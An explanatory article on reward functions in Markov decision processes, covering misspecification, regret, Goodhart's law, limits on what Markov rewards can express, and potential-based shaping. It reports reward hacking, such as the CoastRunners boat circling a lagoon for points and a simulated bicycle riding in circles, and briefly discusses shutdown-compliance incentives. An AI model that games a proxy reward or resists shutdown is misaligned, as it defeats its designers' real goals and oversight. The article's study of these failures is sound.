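# Specifying rewards in Markov decision processes, and what happens when the reward is wrong

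## Sequential decisions, rewards and optimal policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state that depends partly on chance. The aim is to choose actions that maximize the total reward. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s for problems such as equipment maintenance. It has since become the usual framework for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

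Someone writes the reward function of an MDP by hand or fits it to data, and it usually captures only part of what that person wants. Methods for solving the MDP optimize the function as given, so they can produce a policy that earns high reward but is bad for the person's intended goal.

### The parts of the model

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define an MDP by six components:

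- a set of states S, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions A;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a distribution over starting states;
- a reward function R(s, a), which gives a number for each action in each state;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

"Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In principle, this assumption restricts little. Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that a modeller can always expand the state to include whatever part of the history matters.

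A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. Blackwell's *Discrete dynamic programming* describes this multiplier as the present worth of one unit of income some number of days ahead. Discounting keeps the total reward finite when the process runs forever, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the process stops at the next step. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The designer has to choose γ as well as the rewards, and a poor choice of γ can also produce unwanted behaviour.

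### Policies, values and the Bellman equation

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each one. Following a policy from some start produces a run of states and actions, and the return of that run is its discounted total of rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

Because of chance, the same policy can give different returns on different runs. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. If there are finitely many states and actions, at least one optimal policy is deterministic.

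Trying every such policy is out of the question for all but tiny problems. Ten states with four actions each already allow 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, a little over a million. The way round this is the Bellman optimality equation, which the optimal value V⋆ satisfies in every state:

V⋆(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′) ], where the sum is over next states s′.

The best achievable value from a state equals the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states that action could lead to. The expression inside the square brackets is called Q⋆(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. An optimal policy takes an action with the largest Q⋆ in each state.

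Because V⋆ appears on both sides of the equation, we can compute it by repeated substitution. Value iteration starts with any guess at V⋆, substitutes it into the right-hand side to get a new guess, and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so 44 sweeps bring it below one per cent of its original size when γ = 0.9. Policy iteration updates a policy instead. It computes the values of the current policy, switches each state to the action that looks best given those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

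Richard Bellman began working on multistage decision problems in the summer of 1949, as a consultant at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. He was struck that the answer to such a problem is a rule for the decision-maker rather than the set of numbers one might expect, as he recalls in the autobiography passages that Dreyfus collects in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, called a policy optimal if it is "most advantageous according to some preassigned criterion". The same lecture contains the principle of optimality, which the Bellman equation expresses in symbols: whatever the first decision, the remaining decisions must be optimal from the state it leads to.

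The model takes its name from Bellman's *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957), which was motivated by the case of a machine with several possible sources of failure. The state records how many items the machine has produced since someone last examined each source, and the choices are to carry on, inspect or replace. Bellman wanted to minimize the long-run expected cost per item, and proved that under certain conditions the best total over N steps grows in proportion to N, at the same rate from every starting state.

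Ronald Howard came to Markov decision processes through a problem at the retailer Sears, Roebuck. As Howard (2002) recalled, the company needed to decide which customers to send catalogues to, and when. The model had about 50 states and one time step per season. The reward was the marginal profit from a customer's transition minus the cost of the catalogues. Value iteration on a vacuum-tube computer gave a policy that balanced the immediate expected return against the effect of a mailing on the customer's future state. The model predicted a gain of a few per cent, or several million dollars a year. The work led Howard to policy iteration and to a 1960 book on the subject. The reward was easy to specify in this case because the company wanted profit, which its accounts already recorded.

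### Rewards per step and utilities over outcomes

In decision theory, a utility function scores a whole outcome, and a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Maximising expected return is a special case in which the outcome is an entire run and its utility is the discounted sum of the rewards at each step.

Some goals fit this form easily. In Bellman's general problem from the 1954 lecture, the aim is to maximise a function of the final state. This function can serve as the reward at the end, with zero reward before that. For chess, for example, Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, assigns 1 to winning positions, −1 to losing ones and 0 to everything else. The resulting values reflect the worth of protecting a queen without a separate reward for it.

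Other goals depend on the pattern of a run. Suppose a householder does not mind a robot crossing the lawn once a day but objects to a worn track. No score for a single crossing expresses that, because the harm of one crossing depends on how many came before it. The modeller can make a per-step reward work by adding a counter to the state, though this makes the problem larger. Murphy gives a harder case from the video game Minecraft, where an agent is instructed to shear a sheep. A single frame may not show whether the agent has done so, and the researchers who studied the task trained a reward model that looks at a stretch of recent frames. Some preferences cannot be expressed by any reward on the given states and actions, and axioms specify which preferences can be expressed in additive form.

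A person with a preference over outcomes has to convert it into rewards for individual steps before an MDP can use it, and much of the preference can be lost in the conversion.

### A robot and a flowerbed

A delivery robot has to get from a garden gate to the front door. Its reward function gives 10 on arrival and subtracts 1 for each step. The direct route crosses a flowerbed and takes one step. The route that avoids the flowerbed follows a path with two bends and takes three steps. Every run is short, so the discount factor can be 1.

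The Bellman equation is easiest to solve backwards from the door, where the run ends and the value is 0. Moving on from the second bend gives rewards of −1 and 10, so the value there is 9. Moving on from the first bend gives −1 and leads to a state with value 9, so the value there is 8. At the gate, crossing the bed gives −1 + 10 = 9 and taking the path gives −1 + 8 = 7, so the optimal policy crosses the bed.

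Suppose the householder cares about the flowers, and trampling them does damage worth 5 on the same scale. Crossing is then worth 4, while the path is still worth 7. The reward function that includes the damage is the true reward, which correctly ranks policies by what the designer wants. The function the robot has is the proxy reward. Misspecification is any difference between the two that changes how they rank policies.

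By that definition, not every error counts. If the damage is d, the true return from crossing is 9 − d, so crossing remains the better route as long as d is below 2. If the householder would put the damage at 1, the reward function is inaccurate but the robot still takes the right route. Above 2, the path is better, and a robot that crosses loses d − 2 in return. This loss, measured against the best policy for the true reward, is the policy's regret. It is 3 when d = 5 and 48 when d = 50. The threshold also depends on parameters unrelated to the damage, such as the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the path's return under the written reward falls to about 5.4, because the reward at the door comes later, and the householder would lose out only if the damage exceeded about 3.6.

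None of this affects the robot's calculation, which gives 9 and 7 for any d. The Bellman equation accounts for uncertainty about the next state by averaging over the possibilities, but it treats R(s, a) as a known number. Extra planning therefore only makes the robot reach the wrong answer more reliably. Suppose the robot has rough estimates of the two written returns, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 4. It will pick the flowerbed about 64% of the time. If more computation reduces the standard deviation to 1, that rises to 92%, and at 0.5 it is 99.8%. As the standard deviation falls from 4 to 0.5, the average true return drops from about 5.1 to 4.0.

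Uncertainty about the damage could change the robot's choice. If the robot assigned probability q to the damage being 5 and otherwise assumed none, the expected value of crossing would be 9 − 5q, and the robot would choose the path once q exceeded 0.4. The standard formulation does not include this uncertainty because it treats the designer's reward function as certain.

People worried about misspecified objectives long before reinforcement learning. Van Roy begins with King Midas, who wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold and loses his food and his daughter. Van Roy adds that a genie unsure of the king's preferences could have asked about the food first. AI researchers usually quote the warning in the mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes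 bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also described a machine trained on war games, which might win "a nominal victory on points" and lose the country. He concluded that people must make certain "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. Quotations tend to leave out that his warning concerned machines too fast for anyone to interrupt once they are running.

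### Wrong reward, wrong model, weak optimiser

A robot with a good reward function can also end up in the flowers, or fail to reach the door, if its world model (its estimate of the transition probabilities) is wrong. Suppose the model treats the flower bed as firm ground, but the soil is soft and the crossing takes five steps. The robot predicts a return of 9 but collects 5. This gap appears in the robot's own records, and more experience of the garden will close it.

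The optimiser may instead be weak. Murphy discusses sparse rewards, where almost every state and action gives zero reward and a learner can go a long time without feedback. In that case the robot has not found a good policy, even though nothing is wrong with the reward or the garden. More search or a better algorithm helps.

A robot with a misspecified reward predicts 9 and collects 9, so nothing in its data looks wrong. Neither more experience of the garden nor more computation will reveal the problem, because only the householder knows what the reward should have been. One fault can also hide another. A robot that plans too poorly to find the short cut takes the path, and the householder is content until someone installs a better planner.

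### Occupancy, and why value is linear in the reward

Much of the theory of misspecified rewards rests on a different way of writing down the value of a policy. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, in discounted expectation, the policy visits each state and takes each action there:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a), with the sum running over time steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

The expected return is a sum over time of expected discounted rewards. At each time step the expected reward is the sum, over all pairs of state and action, of the probability of that pair times R(s, a). Swapping the order of the two sums collects all the probabilities for a given pair into η(s, a), which leaves

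value = Σ η(s, a) × R(s, a), with the sum running over all pairs of state and action.

The transition probabilities and the policy affect only η, and the reward function appears only in R. So for a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward. Doubling every reward doubles the value, and adding two reward functions adds their values.

In the garden, the policy that crosses the bed has occupancy 1 on the pair (gate, cross) and 0 elsewhere, so its proxy value is the reward for that pair, 9. The policy that takes the path has occupancy 1 on each of three pairs, with proxy rewards −1, −1 and 9, so its proxy value is 7. A policy that crosses with probability p has a mixture of the two occupancies, and its proxy value is 7 + 2p. Under the true reward, which subtracts 5 for damage to the bed, its value is 7 − 3p. Raising p therefore increases the value that the optimiser maximises but makes the householder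 worse off.

Linearity also lets us calculate the effect of a reward error exactly. For any policy, the gap between proxy value and true value is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the error in each pair's reward times the policy's occupancy of that pair. An error of 5 on something the policy does once adds 5 to the gap, and an error of 0.05 on something it does a thousand times adds 50, so one cannot judge a reward function by the size of its errors alone. The occupancies also depend on the optimiser, which tends to favour pairs whose proxy reward is too high.

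Karwowski and colleagues describe this geometrically, treating each occupancy measure as a point in a space with one coordinate per state-action pair. The points that some policy can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. The reward function is a direction in the same space, and optimising it means going as far in that direction as the polytope allows, which always leads to a corner or to several tied ones. If the direction turns slightly, the best corner usually stays the same, but at some angle the optimum jumps to another corner, as it does in the garden example at d = 2.

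### Goodhart's law

Economists had met a version of this problem when statistics were used as policy targets. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski and colleagues illustrate it with exams. Marks normally rise with knowledge, but a student under enough pressure to score well may cheat, which raises the mark without adding knowledge. Applied to an MDP, the law predicts that optimising a proxy will at first improve the true return too, but beyond some point will reduce it. "Reward hacking" commonly means doing well on the proxy and badly on the true reward, though its formal definitions differ.

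The two-route garden is too simple to show the initial improvement, but a third option is enough to produce it. Let the robot also be able to stay at the gate, which ends the run with a return of 0 by either reward. To vary the strength of optimisation, one can use a rule from Karwowski and colleagues that picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q⋆/α), where Q⋆ comes from the proxy. A large α gives near-random choice, and as α shrinks the rule approaches strict maximisation. With damage of 5, the rule gives these figures:

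| α | Crosses bed | Takes path | Stays at gate | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 33% | 33% | 33% | 5.33 | 3.67 |
| 10 | 45% | 37% | 18% | 6.62 | 4.37 |
| 3 | 64% | 33% | 3% | 8.06 | 4.86 |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | under 1% | 8.76 | 4.36 |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 9.00 | 4.00 |

The true return rises at first because the robot stops idling at the gate, which improves both returns. Once hardly any idling is left, the robot can raise the proxy return further only by moving trips from the path to the flowerbed. The proxy return rises with each row of the table, so someone watching only that column would see steady progress.

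Karwowski and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in many small artificial MDPs, including grids, random transition tables and branching trees. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, blended each pair in different proportions to get proxies at different distances from the true reward, and optimised each proxy increasingly hard. The true return dropped from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. Random rewards are not much like the ones people write, so this figure can't be used to estimate how often a real design will go wrong, but it does show that the effect can occur without special construction. The drop also leaves out some of the harm, because it is measured from the highest return reached during optimisation rather than from the return of the best available policy. In the garden example, the drop is 0.86 and the regret is 3.

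## A two-state task that no reward function can express

An automatic feeder gives a cat one meal in the morning and one in the evening, and each meal can be wet or dry food. The owner wants the cat to have one of each every day and does not mind which comes first. This is a Markov decision process with two states (morning and evening) and two actions (wet and dry). Morning always leads to evening and evening to the next morning, so every policy visits both states.

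Of the four deterministic policies, WD serves wet food in the morning and dry in the evening, DW does the reverse, and WW and DD serve the same food twice. The owner accepts WD and DW and rejects the other two. No reward function on these states and actions makes WD and DW optimal without also making WW and DD optimal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the same task with unnamed states and actions.

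### The proof

Suppose some reward function makes both WD and DW optimal. Because WD is optimal and visits both states, wet must be optimal in the morning and dry in the evening. Because DW is also optimal, so are dry in the morning and wet in the evening. Both actions are then optimal in both states. Any policy that takes an optimal action in every state is optimal, so WW and DD are optimal too.

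The owner might settle for less. WD and DW need not tie, as long as both have a higher value than WW and DD. That is impossible too. Starting in the morning, the value of WD is

V(WD) = [R(morning, wet) + γ R(evening, dry)] / (1 − γ²),

where the denominator comes from repeating the same two meals every day. The other three values have the same form. Adding V(WD) to V(DW) uses each of the four rewards exactly once, and so does adding V(WW) to V(DD), so the two sums are equal. If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, their sum would be higher as well.

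A reward function can still produce behaviour the owner likes. With a reward of 1 for wet food in the morning and 1 for dry food in the evening, WD is the only optimal policy. But DW, which the owner likes just as much, has the lowest value of the four policies. If the shop delivers wet food at midday, so that the morning meal has to be dry, DW earns nothing and DD earns 1 every evening, so the feeder will serve dry food twice.

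### Adding memory to the state

The problem goes away if the state records what the cat had for breakfast. Evening then splits into two states, "evening after wet" and "evening after dry", and the reward can be 1 for serving the other kind of food in the evening and 0 for everything else. Repeating a food now earns nothing and both orders earn 1 a day, so the feeder is free to start with either.

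As with the counter for lawn crossings, the reward depends only on the present state and action, so it is still Markov. This task needs one extra state, but a goal that depended on the exact sequence of the last ten meals would need 1,024 versions of each state. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for studying rewards that do not depend on history.

### Which tasks a reward can express

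To find out how general the failure is, Abel and colleagues first had to say what a task is. They considered three answers:

- a set of acceptable policies, as with the cat feeder;
- an ordering of policies, which may have many ranks and may leave some pairs unranked;
- an ordering of trajectories, meaning runs of a fixed number of steps, so that the designer can prefer a safe arrival within thirty steps to a late one.

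A reward function expresses a task if the values it gives policies from the starting state (or the returns it gives trajectories) match the designer's classification. Abel and colleagues proved that each of the three kinds of task includes cases that no Markov reward function can express. The two-state example proves this for all three, and changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities does not make the task expressible. They also describe a second kind of failure, in which the designer accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in a state neither policy ever reaches. This failure is less troubling because the two policies behave identically.

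Their proofs contain a test that can show that no reward function expresses a task. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in a single state can improve it, so one can get from any acceptable policy to an optimal one by changing one state at a time, improving the policy at each step. If a reward function expresses the task, every policy better than an acceptable one is also acceptable, so every policy along the way must be acceptable. The task that accepts only WD and DW fails this test because the two policies differ in both states, and changing the action in only one state gives WW or DD, which are unacceptable. The task of crossing a grid in any direction, as long as the robot always moves in the same direction, fails for the same reason. Its four acceptable policies are "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down", and changing the direction in one square breaks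 the rule.

Abel and colleagues turned the test into an algorithm. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. List the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. Compute the occupancy measure of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value and every fringe policy to fall short of it by at least ε.
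4. Make ε as large as possible. If it is positive, return the rewards; otherwise, report that no reward function exists.

Value is linear in the reward, so steps 3 and 4 form a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. For the cat feeder, WW and DD would each have to fall short by ε, but the two pairs have equal sums, so ε cannot be positive and the algorithm returns failure. The method requires that rewards can take any numerical value. Abel and colleagues proved that a version restricted to finitely many reward values is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

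They also ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. At nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real goals are probably more coherent than random sets. Another negative result applies when a designer is unsure which environment the agent will work in. A task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

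### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

Much of reinforcement learning rests on a more optimistic assumption. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. The paper starts from preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) rather than over policies. Because chance affects what happens, the preferences must also cover lotteries, which yield different histories with given probabilities.

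The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1940s theorem is the basis of expected utility theory. They proved that a preference over lotteries satisfies these conditions exactly when it ranks the lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

The first condition, completeness, requires that for any two lotteries the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who thinks that justice and mercy have no common measure may violate it, judging that neither of two sentencing policies is better but also that they are not equally good. If the policies were tied, a slight improvement to one would make the person prefer it, but here it does not.

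Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Individuals mostly accept this on reflection, but groups can violate it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three responses, in which two thirds of the pooled judgements favour the first over the second, two thirds the second over the third, and two thirds the third over the first. This happens, for instance, if three equal groups rank them 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. A reward function that matched these majorities would have to score the first response above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first, which is impossible.

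Under independence, a person who prefers A to B must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C. A limit on risk can break this rule. Suppose a courier firm wants as many deliveries as possible, provided the daily chance of a crash is no more than 1%. The fast route gives 10 deliveries with a 2% chance of a crash, and the slow route gives 6 with no risk, so the firm chooses the slow route. If a coin toss decides each morning whether the van goes out, the fast route carries a 1% risk and averages 5 deliveries, against 3 for the slow route, so the firm switches to the fast one. Bowling and colleagues show the same kind of reversal in constrained MDPs, where the agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another within a limit.

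Strict priorities violate the fourth condition, continuity. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. Suppose the courier firm puts safety before everything else, so that no number of deliveries makes up for any added chance of a crash. It prefers 10 deliveries to 6, and 6 to a crash. It prefers a gamble between 10 deliveries and a crash to a certain 6 only if the chance of a crash is zero. At any higher chance it prefers the certain 6, so no gamble is exactly as good. A large penalty only approximates this preference. If a crash counts as −1,000,000 deliveries, a firm that maximises the expected total will still take the gamble when the chance of a crash is below about four in a million.

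These four conditions already guarantee a reward of a sort, since one can define the reward at each step as the change in the utility of the history so far. That reward may depend on everything that has happened, however. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, it requires that for any step t and any two continuations A and B

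u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. What happens now can shrink the stakes of what comes later, but it cannot reverse which continuation is better.

The cat's owner violates this condition. Dry food is the better dinner after a wet breakfast, and wet food is better after a dry one, so the equation requires each to have a higher utility than the other as a continuation. The conflict disappears once the state includes breakfast, because "dry after wet" and "dry after dry" are then different events.

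The theorem of Bowling and colleagues is that a preference satisfies all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward r and discount γ represent it. The main step of the proof is short. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and define r(t) as the utility of the step t on its own. The equation above then becomes

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A),

which is the usual recursive formula for a return. The reward hypothesis is therefore true of goals that meet the five conditions and false of all others. That leaves open how many real goals meet them.

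### Is one number enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes the different and bolder claim that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities found in natural and artificial intelligence. It argues that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. It also argues for working on the general problem of maximising reward, because a solution would cover the special cases, whereas methods designed for several objectives or for risk usually do not generalise.

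They are partly right about risk. An investor who values the square root of total profit is averse to risk and satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. A Markov reward can represent this goal if the state includes the running total of profit. But the courier firm's cap on the probability of a crash violates independence, one of the four conditions.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that an agent with several objectives should receive a vector of rewards, one for each objective. One of their arguments is that weighted sums miss some reasonable compromises. Suppose three routes score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and quiet. Under any weighted average, at least one of the first two routes scores 5 or more and the third scores 4, so no weighting selects the balanced route. This is a stronger objection to fixed weights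 than to scalar rewards. Someone who judges a trip by its worse score can give that score as a single reward at the end, and the balanced route then earns 4 while the other two earn 0.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that vector rewards are more general than scalar ones, not less, because a single reward is a vector of length one. They add that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, whereas the contribution of each objective can't be recovered from a total.

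Strict priorities are their strongest example, because in general no single number can represent them. In the 1950s, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that when continuity fails, utility becomes a list of numbers. Lists are compared like words in a dictionary, so the second numbers matter only if the first are equal. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) extended this to MDPs in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. If nothing can make up for one kind of outcome, it is enough to compare policies first by their probability of avoiding it, then by their expected utility given that they do. Under a condition similar to discounting, some deterministic policy is still optimal from every starting state. Constrained MDPs lack this property, and their best policies may have to choose actions at random.

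How much this matters depends on whether the reward has to work in more than one environment. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that an ordinary reward may be enough in a known and fixed environment. Suppose that whenever two policies have different crash risks, those risks differ by at least 0.001, and that no two policies differ by more than 10 in other rewards. A crash penalty above 10,000 will then make the safest policy optimal. The same penalty could be too small in another environment with smaller differences in risk.

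Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, find the same difficulty in instructions to shut down. A fixed bonus for complying must outweigh everything the machine could gain by carrying on, and that gain grows with the number of tasks it has left. They instead put the instruction first in a dictionary-style ordering, because an infinite bonus would make all the machine's tasks equally good. But they note that a robot that put "do not kill" strictly first in such an ordering might refuse to drive at all, since driving always carries some chance of killing someone.

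Benavoli and colleagues also examine forced choices between options when a person's preferences are incomplete. Suppose someone compares two answers to a question, one scoring 8 for accuracy and 3 for clarity, the other 4 and 8. The first is better overall if accuracy has more than five ninths of the weight. A person with no settled weights will choose differently on different days, and an observer who assumes a single utility function will treat the inconsistency as error. Preference data for training language models usually come from forced choices of this kind. Benavoli and colleagues would let people answer that two options are incomparable, and would learn several utilities instead of one. One option would then count as better only if it has the higher value under all of them. Many comparisons would remain undecided and have to be settled some other way.

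None of these critics wants to abandon reward altogether. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, recommend keeping it while recognising that writing down a reward function forces the goal to fit the five conditions. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a wider range of ways to specify goals. They list constraints, strict priorities, risk-sensitive objectives and temporal logic (formulas about what must happen before or until something else) as more expressive than Markov reward, but stress that ease of computation also matters. Markov rewards work directly with the Bellman equation, which is a good reason to use them for goals that fit the five conditions.

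### When a suitable reward exists

The robot in the flowerbed and the cat feeder go wrong for different reasons. The householder could have fixed the robot by subtracting 5 for trampling the flowers, so a suitable reward existed but nobody had written it. No set of reward numbers works for the two-state feeder, so its owner has to change the state or specify the goal in another way.

The two-state feeder has no true reward, so the terms "misspecification" and "regret" do not apply to it. Once the state includes breakfast, there is a true reward, and the owner can misspecify it, for instance by rewarding wet food because the cat seems to enjoy it more.

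Even when a suitable reward exists, it may not be the obvious one. Abel and colleagues tested this in a small grid with a flag to reach and a fire to avoid, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. The task was to follow either of two very cautious policies, under which the agent gets past the fire only by moving at right angles to the safe direction and waiting for a slip to carry it on. With the usual reward of +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, the agent learned slightly different behaviour. With a reward from the algorithm, it learned one of the two cautious policies exactly.

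The algorithm needs a list of the acceptable policies, but a designer who has that list already knows how the agent should behave. Bowling and colleagues give another algorithm that works from preferences over histories. It sorts short histories from worst to best, then, for each history in between, finds the odds at which a gamble between the best and the worst is equally good. The designer does not need to know the right policy but must answer questions about odds consistently, and the algorithm assumes that the five conditions hold.

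## A racing boat that never finishes: rewarding progress instead of the goal

A reward for winning a race is easy to write, since the agent receives it once, at the finish line. But it is hard to learn from, because an untrained agent steers almost at random and may never reach the line. Designers therefore often add rewards for progress along the way, a practice called reward shaping. If these added rewards are poorly chosen, the policy that maximizes reward is to keep collecting them without finishing the race.

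The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game doesn't directly award points for progress around the course, only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes how the company's researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. They had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

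The trained agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets and turned in a large circle there, timing its laps to knock the targets over just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course in the normal way. The optimiser was not at fault, because circling earned more reward than finishing the race.

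### When circling beats finishing

A small decision problem reproduces this. At each step the boat can finish, which pays 10 and ends the run, or circle, which pays 1 and leaves it where it was. Circling forever has the value

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which exceeds 10 once the discount factor γ is above 0.9. At γ = 0.8 circling is worth 5, so the boat finishes at once. At γ = 0.99 it is worth 100, so the boat never finishes.

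Circling for n steps and then finishing is never better than both circling forever and finishing immediately, because its return is a weighted average of theirs, 1/(1 − γ) and 10. But a mixture can be best when the race has a time limit. If the race lasts 50 steps and there is no discounting, the best policy circles for 49 steps and finishes on the last, for a return of 59. Someone who checked only whether the boat finished would miss the circling.

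A bigger prize can fix the problem, but how big it must be depends on the discount factor. It must be more than 100 at γ = 0.99 and more than 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Lowering γ doesn't always work, because it also reduces the value of a distant prize. If the boat needs four extra steps to reach the line, the prize is worth 10γ⁴ at the start, which is less than 1/(1 − γ) at every discount factor.

In its post, OpenAI suggested three ways to give the agent more information about what people want. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to complete the course. People could rate its runs, and a few ratings might have been enough to stop the circling. Or the agent could infer from many similar games that finishing is usually the point. OpenAI also warned that this kind of inference can go wrong, since an agent might learn from many racing games that leaving the road carries only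 a small penalty, and then assume the same where leaving the road is dangerous.

### A bicycle that rides in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) described the same problem almost two decades earlier. Randløv and Alstrøm's agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

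The bicycle earns reward as it approaches the goal on one half of each circle, and it isn't penalised for moving away on the other half. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, a circle with a radius of 30 metres earns the reward for 60 metres of progress, so 17 laps earn more than a straight ride to a goal a kilometre away.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce this to a line of four positions with the goal beyond the last. Each move left or right along the line earns −1, the step into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If a designer adds 3 to the reward for each move right, a step right and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so moving back and forth forever earns more than any trip to the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 from the reward for each move left, the same two steps earn 2 − 4 = −2, as they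 did without the bonus.

### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe in this way. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential. To the reward for moving from state s to state s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The new reward has the same optimal policies as the old one, whatever the transition probabilities. The term "potential" comes from physics. A potential depends only on position, like height on a hillside, so a walk that ends where it began gains no height overall.

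The proof adds up the discounted bonuses along a run s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) note in *Calculus on MDPs* that if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so the bonus shifts every policy's value by the same amount. The ranking of policies and the regret of each one stay the same.

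In the boat problem, suppose finishing earns a reward of 10 and circling earns 0, with γ = 0.99. If the lagoon has a potential of 5 and the finish has a potential of 0, each step of circling now earns 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05, for a discounted total of −5 over an endless run. Finishing now earns 10 − 5 = 5, which is still 10 more than circling.

If runs stop after finitely many steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish, and a high potential in one final state could make the agent prefer to end there. Setting the potential of every final state to 0 removes this problem.

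A good potential can make learning much easier. If Φ were the optimal value V⋆, the best action in each state would have an expected shaped reward of 0 and every worse action would have a negative one, so the agent would only have to look one step ahead. A designer who knew V⋆ would not need a learning agent, but a rough estimate can help. For a grid in which a move succeeds about 80% of the time and each step costs 1, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential. For a grid with flags to collect in order, their potential rose with the number already collected, as Klassen describes.

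In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared a learner that receives these bonuses with one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its estimates of action values. The two make the same updates throughout learning. A potential-based bonus therefore works like a first guess about which states are good, and experience can correct it.

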